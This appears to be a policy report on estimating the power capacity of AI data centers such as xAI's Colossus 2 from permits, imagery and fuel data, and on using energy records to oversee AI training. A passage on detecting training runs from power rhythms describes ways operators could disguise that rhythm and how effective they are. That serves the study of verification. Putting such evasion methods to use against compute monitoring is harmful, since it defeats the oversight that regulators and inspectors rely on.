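| 15 of 27 turbines running | 204–339 | 146–242 | 70,000–116,000 |
| 260 MW of grid power as well | 755 | 539 | 258,000 |
| GB300 servers in place of GB200 | 495 | 354 | 145,000 |

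**Turbine ratings.** The Memphis permit implies 16.5 MW for each Solar SMT-130, while the Southaven complaint uses 13 MW for the same model. The difference is 49 MW over 14 turbines, enough for about 17,000 GPUs. The higher figure is probably closer to the nameplate capacity, since SpaceX also used about 16.5 MW for this model in its Brownsville registration. If the lower figure describes output in hot weather, it probably understates the turbines' output in January. It was still adequate for the NAACP's complaint, which claims a plant capacity of "at least" 495 MW.

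**Spare units.** Nebius's fuel cell contract and Williams's Ohio plants both imply a reserve of about a quarter of installed capacity. xAI may have accepted a smaller reserve because it had batteries, which can briefly cover a turbine failure.

**Grid power.** Cleanview lists no utility power at Colossus 2, so the best assumption is zero. The 260 MW in the table is the smallest supply the Memphis utility was studying for the site in May 2025.

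The same assumption would give far too low an estimate for Colossus 1. Its 12 remaining turbines provide about 198 MW, which would support 141 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives 340 MW, calculated from about 230,000 GPUs that Elon Musk disclosed. Anthropic, which rents the site, has described it as more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs. Adding the site's 300 MW of grid power to the turbines' output gives 498 MW, which would support 356 MW of IT power, within 5 percent of Epoch AI's estimate.

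**Running units.** The range in the table comes from thermal images that the drone took in late January, and the computers could have needed more power at other times.

Under the most favorable assumptions about turbine ratings and peak PUE, the plant could have supplied about 217,000 GPUs without grid power. The lowest estimate from the thermal images is 70,000 GPUs. An estimate from the turbines alone would therefore have needed a threefold range to reflect the uncertainty.

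### How the Southaven estimate compares with SpaceX's figures

SpaceX later disclosed enough to check the result. According to its *S-1/A*, a filing for its public share offering, the first cluster at Colossus 2 had about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power". SpaceX does not define either term. A GB200 module contains two GPUs, but 210 MW is only 1.9 kilowatts per processor. That is about what one GPU and its share of a server need, so SpaceX must be counting GPUs, not modules.

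Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes "compute power" to mean the power of the AI servers and multiplies it by 1.14 to get 239 MW of IT power. It dates the first cluster to October 2025 and the second to April 2026. If those dates are right, the simplest estimate for January was 48 percent too high for IT power and 54 percent too high for GPUs.

Most of the error comes from counting the nine newest turbines, which did not yet have their pollution controls in early January. The first 18 would support 253 MW and 121,000 GPUs, both within about 10 percent of the figures based on SpaceX's filing. By those figures, Colossus 2 had about a quarter of a gigawatt of IT power in January, when Musk called it the first gigawatt training cluster.

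By April the turbines appeared too few to power the two clusters, which needed about 490 MW for IT equipment, or 588 MW in total at a peak PUE of 1.2 and 686 MW at 1.4. The NAACP counted at least 27 turbines in an image from April 7, and those 27 could supply only 495 MW. Some of the 19 turbines that xAI added that spring had probably arrived without being spotted. The turbine ratings may also have been too low, or the second cluster may not yet have reached full power.

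The estimates agree better in June, when Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 946 MW of IT power. It based that figure on SpaceX's account of its chips, including an expansion of 220,000 GPUs that the company still described as a future phase. Epoch AI also estimated about 850 MW from its cooling model and about 900 MW from the turbines. These two estimates confirm that xAI had installed enough cooling and generation for the expansion, but not that all the chips were there.

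### What each kind of evidence is best at

| Evidence | Best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Air permits | Plans, often before construction | Developers change their plans, and exempt turbines are missing |
| Satellite and aerial images | Equipment installed by a given date | They do not show load, and analysts can misidentify equipment |
| Thermal images | Which turbines are hot at one moment | They give little idea of output |
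| Fuel and generation data | Actual use over a day, month or year | Seldom public for a single site |
| Company disclosures | Chip types and numbers | Companies choose what to publish and may not define their terms |

Permits are most useful before a site exists, when there is nothing to photograph. They usually give the full size of a project but are much less reliable about its timing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) used permits and other sources to forecast that Colossus 2 would reach 1 GW of total facility power in February 2026 and Abilene in July. By Epoch AI's later estimates, Colossus 2 passed that level between April and June, and Abilene in about November.

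Satellite images are better at showing how far construction has progressed, and they can expose false claims. Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman site were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that parts of the foundations were missing in an image taken 18 days earlier.

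Images can also show when a company removes equipment. In September 2025, xAI had removed some of the chillers at Colossus 1 while it installed cooling towers, so Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the site's usable IT power from 340 to 268 MW until November. The air permit covers turbines, so it would not have shown this change.

Researchers disagree about how much images can show about computing. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that it is hard to determine chip numbers, chip types or power use from images. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that satellites cannot see chips inside a building but considers images good enough for broad capacity estimates. In its example, Colossus 1, it uses the cooling equipment to estimate a wide range of about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. A chip count narrows that range much more than a better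 photograph would.

Fuel data are the best evidence of a site's power use, but they measure average use rather than capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the data centers it tracks typically average 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity. If gas deliveries show that a plant averages 300 MW, the data center's total capacity is probably 375 to 500 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.4, this gives about 270 to 360 MW of IT power. Treating the 300 MW average as the site's capacity would give only 214 MW of IT power.

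### Testing estimates against measured load

No published study appears to have compared permit-based estimates for a group of AI data centers with their metered electricity use. The checks at Abilene and Colossus 2 use capacities that companies announced, which may differ from the power the sites draw.

The lack of measurements affects research on data centers generally. Uptime Institute (2026), a data center research organization, cites a 2024 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study whose upper estimate of US data center power use was about 50 percent above the lower one for 2025 and nearly 80 percent above it for 2028. The laboratory's researchers attributed part of the uncertainty to operators not disclosing how their equipment performs.

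Maksimov wants Congress to require operators to report electricity use to the EIA, with separate figures for computing equipment and cooling. Analysts could then calculate each site's PUE instead of assuming 1.2 or 1.4, and check whether permits and cooling units are reliable ways to estimate IT power.

Vantage's VA2 data center in Virginia is the closest thing to a public test so far. Its backup generators suggest a peak load of 107 to 129 MW, while its turbines' running hours in 2025 imply an average of no more than 90 MW. The average was therefore at most 70 to 84 percent of the estimated peak, which is consistent with the usual 60 to 80 percent. Running hours are a rough substitute for metered load, and the 15-minute load records that Vantage must keep on site would allow a much better test.

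## What the records can and cannot show about AI training

To oversee the training of large AI models, a government would need to know five things about a data center: that it exists, who controls it, how much computing it can do, when it starts operating, and whether it is training a model. Energy records are good evidence that a site exists and fair evidence of its size. They often don't name the company that uses the computers, and no public record is detailed enough to show whether a model is being trained there.

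### Existence, size and start date

A self-powered AI campus is hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, cites a test in which a satellite image classifier found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed only four, all 3.2 MW or smaller. Ten megawatts can run roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the gas plants that developers build for AI campuses are usually at least 100 MW.

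Permits also give advance notice of a plant, unless it is exempt, as at Southaven. The records are usually enough to tell a 100 MW site from a 1,000 MW one, but they are less useful for determining start dates, because the chips may start running months after the building looks finished.

A site's size matters to an overseer because it limits how large a training run can be. Researchers measure a run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes (FLOP). Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that about 20,000 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. That is the limit in two of the agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. The first cluster at Colossus 2 has about 110,000 newer GPUs, equivalent to about 278,000 H100s, and at the same efficiency it would need less than two months. A permit can therefore rule out such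 a run at a small site, but at a large one it shows only that the run is possible.

### Who controls a site

The company named on an air permit may be several steps removed from the one that runs the computers. MZX Tech LLC, which holds the Southaven permit, is a Wyoming company with its main office in Texas. The NAACP's complaint traces it to X.AI Corp., a Nevada corporation based in California, and then to SpaceX.

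Wyoming does not make limited liability companies name their owners publicly, so the state's company register would probably not have shown the connection to xAI. The air filings did, because an xAI vice president signed them. A "responsible official" has to certify every application for a federal operating permit, so the signatory is worth looking up even when the company's name is unfamiliar.

The NAACP's lawyers alleged SpaceX's ownership "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they lack direct knowledge. SpaceX's share-offering papers confirmed the ownership about seven weeks later, but an overseer could not count on a private company to provide such confirmation.

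Tenants are harder to identify from permits than parent companies. Anthropic rents Colossus 1, but the air permit there belongs to CTC Property, a SpaceX subsidiary, and a tenant has no reason to appear on it. The land can also be sold while the permit stays in the developer's name. In West Texas, Pacifico Energy holds an air permit for up to 7.65 GW of gas generation at the proposed GW Ranch campus, and Amazon has acquired the site, according to Techstrong IT's *Big Tech Was Green Until AI Needed a Few More Gigawatts* (2026).

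The tenant is often the most important company for oversight because it decides what to train. Even after analyzing a site thoroughly, Epoch AI sometimes does not know who uses the computers or how they are shared, because the rental terms are often secret. AI Now Institute's *Require Comprehensive Reporting* proposes requiring developers to name every company in a project, including shell companies, operators, end users and financiers.

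### Training or serving users

The same chips can train a model or run a finished one for users (inference), so neither a site's capacity nor its annual fuel use shows which it is doing. Suppose one data center trains models at a steady 300 MW all year. Another serves users and swings between 200 MW at night and 400 MW during the day, also averaging 300 MW. At a heat rate of 10,000 Btu per kWh, each would burn about 26 million dekatherms of gas a year.

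Hourly data would distinguish those two sites, because demand for inference rises and falls with users' activity. But a steady load is weak evidence of training, since a company could also produce one by serving users on several continents or running large batches of inference overnight. Koopmanschap and Barten add that cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chip factories also draw steady power.

Training has a more distinctive power pattern at much shorter intervals. In a large run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect this cycle. Their method tracks the cycle as its timing drifts, which happens when a chip slows down or overheats.

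On simulated data, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It needs at least two readings a second, far more than any public record provides.

| Record | Interval | Available for a self-powered site? |
|---|---|---|
| EPA greenhouse gas report | Year | Usually, unless EPA ends the program |
| Form EIA-923 | Month or year | Only if the plant connects to the grid |
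| Pipeline's scheduled quantities | Day | If an interstate pipeline delivers directly |
| EPA's continuous monitor data | Hour | Few of these plants clearly have to report |
| Turbine load log at Vantage's VA2 | 15 minutes | Vantage keeps it on site |
| Meter tested by Kimpson and colleagues | Half a second | No public record |

An operator could try to disguise the rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight methods, and only one, making the amount of work vary extremely from step to step, was effective against the detector. In its strongest form, it hid up to 73 percent of five-minute windows, but the detector still caught at least 87 percent of runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, a model trained this way also needed roughly two to almost four times as much computing to reach the same quality.

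These results have not been tested at a real data center. The simulated traces represent one dominant workload with a few smaller ones, and any other machinery with a similar cycle would set off the detector. The main tests also assume that nothing between the chips and the meter smooths the power. That assumption is doubtful at self-powered sites, where developers install batteries partly to protect their generators from sudden swings. A meter on the generators might miss the cycle entirely, so an inspector would want one on the cables between the batteries and the computers.

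### How much of the world the records cover

Epoch AI's database is the best public measure of how much this kind of research can cover. It covers an estimated 46 percent of the world total, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. The range is wide partly because the world total is itself an estimate, based on chip sales. In September, the database covered 44 percent, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By the latest count, it had 99 sites with 20.4 GW of total capacity.

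Epoch AI also uses sources other than permits, so the 46 percent does not measure what permits alone could reveal. The database leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and may be missing many data centers below 100 MW. Together, these missing sites could hold a lot of computing capacity.

Chip sales data cover more AI chips than site records do. Epoch AI, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. An overseer could therefore know who bought a chip without knowing where it is. For the remaining chips, site records might be the only way to identify the owner.

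Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, where air permits are often online. Elsewhere, Epoch AI may find no permitting documents. It can still estimate what already stands on a site, and in November it estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. But without permits, it has much less evidence of what a company plans to build next. The Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite images as one way to verify future AI agreements, partly because the images do not depend on a country's filing rules.

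European Union rules require data centers above 500 kW to report their energy use and computing capacity. No US agency routinely collects data on computing capacity. According to NEPIC, an English industry group, the EU plans to release only national and EU-wide totals and keep figures for individual sites confidential. Britain has no equivalent reporting requirement. European law also requires permits for combustion plants above 50 MW of heat input, so a large gas plant at a data center should have a public file in Europe too.

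Ireland may soon have many such plants. According to CleanTechnica (2026), its utility regulator announced in December 2025 that data centers seeking a grid connection must install generators or batteries that can meet their full demand. The sites must also supply power to the grid when needed, so they would have grid meters as well.

Some power sources need no air permit anywhere. Solar panels and batteries emit nothing, but supplying a steady 100 MW would take roughly 400 MW of panels, which would cover a few thousand acres and be easy to see from above. A nuclear reactor also needs no air permit for its main output, but in the United States it would need a federal license, which involves far more paperwork than a gas turbine does. These sources are therefore a greater problem in countries that keep their nuclear or military sites secret.

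### Energy records in proposed AI agreements

Since at least 2024, researchers have suggested enforcing limits on AI by monitoring electricity use. That year, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* proposed using grid data to find unauthorized data centers. Inspectors would get the data through espionage or from their own devices. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include power monitoring. Most were written with the grid in mind.

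The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would make owners declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Inspectors would visit places with unusually high power use, including aluminum smelters, to check that nobody had converted them into data centers. The draft rates power monitoring as very useful for international inspectors at sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, and assigns it no role at smaller sites.

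Scher and colleagues reason that a large data center needs transmission lines, which are visible in satellite images. A site with its own gas plant may not need them. It does need a pipeline, exhaust stacks and cooling equipment, so inspectors could still find it by looking for those instead.

Power monitoring also could not directly enforce the draft treaty's main limit, a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could pass that limit in under three hours, and a run that short would barely show up in a daily gas figure. The draft therefore relies on inspectors and chip monitoring inside each declared site.

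*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) covers off-grid power and suggests surveillance of it. It notes that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, within the output range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers, so a government might be able to power a site covertly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the records of companies that supply data centers. Turbine and fuel cell orders would suit that approach, since few factories make large units and a 130 MW plant needs several.

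Parshall studies much smaller clusters. Sixteen H100s with cooling draw about 26 kW, as much as 20 homes. Parshall proposes finding such clusters by comparing the power that enters each part of the grid with what customers' meters record. BC Hydro, a Canadian utility, used this method to find illegal cannabis farms that drew about as much power, and cut electricity theft by more than 80 percent.

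The comparison requires a trusted meter on the supply side, and Parshall leaves off-grid power for future work. Parshall argues in a footnote that a factory with its own generators would still leave evidence in its monthly generation reports. Off-grid plants generally do not file those reports, so the argument fails for the type of site AI developers are now building.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider off-grid generation a fairly easy way to avoid power monitoring at any scale. They warn that policies encouraging companies to bring their own power may make off-grid generation normal. Another private gas plant will not look suspicious if hundreds of legitimate data centers already have one.

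None of these proposals sets out detailed rules for on-site generation, but Parshall's method suggests what such rules could require. An inspector would need a list of every generator, a meter on the fuel and another on the electricity going to each building. The plant's output should then match what the declared computers and cooling use, plus losses and any exports. A persistent gap could mean undeclared computers.

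### Reporting proposals in the United States

American proposals mostly concern electricity prices and grid reliability, but some would give an AI overseer useful data. In a March 2026 letter released by Senator Warren's office, senators asked EIA to require annual reports of large users' hourly, annual and peak consumption. They argued that the government needed the data to check whether companies kept their White House pledge to secure their own power. EIA replied in April that the approval it was using required its pilot surveys to be voluntary.

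On November 27 the agency proposed Form EIA-872, a permanent annual survey of data centers with at least 1 MW of IT design capacity, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). This threshold does not depend on a grid connection, so the survey should include off-grid sites that Forms 860 and 923 miss. EIA is accepting public comments until January 26 and plans to start the survey in 2027. It expects 1,400 responses a year, but the notice does not state whether answering would be mandatory.

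The survey would be of limited use for oversight even if every company answered. EIA would publish only totals, under a confidentiality law that lets agencies use the answers only for statistics, so an official who suspected an illegal training run could not look up the site's response.

The Data Center Oversight Act, which Representative Eugene Vindman introduced in late October, would instead have EIA publish each data center's ownership and its energy and water use, and companies that failed to report could be fined up to $1 million a day (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*). The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

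Maksimov would go further on use by requiring operators to report electricity for training separately from electricity for inference. This is the only one of the American proposals that addresses training directly. An agency would need something like Kimpson and colleagues' meter to check the operators' figures. ARI, the advocacy group that published Maksimov's paper, also wants reports to cover power sources and backup generators.

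### Should self-powered sites have to report?

The main argument for a reporting duty is that no independent party keeps a full record of a self-powered site's electricity use. When a data center buys from the grid, the utility measures its load and has a financial reason to do so accurately. When a site is off-grid, only the operator has the complete record. Some of the largest AI sites are off-grid, so a reporting system that relies on utilities would have its biggest gaps at the sites an AI overseer most needs data on.

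Cost is a weak objection to annual reporting. EIA estimates that its survey would take 12,200 hours a year and cost about $1.16 million, or roughly $830 per response. Epoch AI puts the cost of building a data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Tamper-resistant meters that take two readings a second would cost more than a form, but very little compared with the site.

Companies have a better case on trade secrets. Rivals could use a site's hourly load to estimate how many chips it runs and when a new cluster starts. Readings every half second would reveal more, since the rhythm of a training run depends partly on the model's size and how the company divides the work. An agency could protect this information by leaving the raw readings at the site and taking only the test result. Annual figures are much less sensitive, and air permits already make rough estimates possible.

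A public file on a site's fuel supply, backup power and hourly load could also help someone plan an attack, and xAI has told a court that the US military uses its models to choose targets. Permits and pipeline filings already show much of the physical layout. The security risk is a reason to give detailed operating data only to regulators, but neighbors and outside researchers would then still have to rely on the permits.

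Operators can also point to several overlapping duties. According to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, Congress passed a bill on December 1 that requires EIA to add computing sites to Form 861. FERC has approved a registry for the PJM region of customers that use 50 MW or more. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation has proposed reliability standards for computing loads of the same size.

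Another form might well repeat what a grid-connected data center's utility already reports. But an off-grid site could fall outside all three measures, because utilities file Form 861 and the other two also concern loads on the grid. EIA could avoid most duplication by adding questions about on-site generation and fuel to Form EIA-872 and dropping the grid-connection test from its power plant forms.

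*Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the technology policy institute ITIF, objects more broadly that electricity use is a problem only if it raises bills, weakens the grid or harms the environment. ITIF would rather have the government measure energy per unit of useful work, because rules based on consumption could penalize a company merely for being large. This is a reasonable point about energy policy, but it has less force for AI oversight, because the proposed agreements would limit the amount of computing, and an efficient site can train a larger model with the same power.
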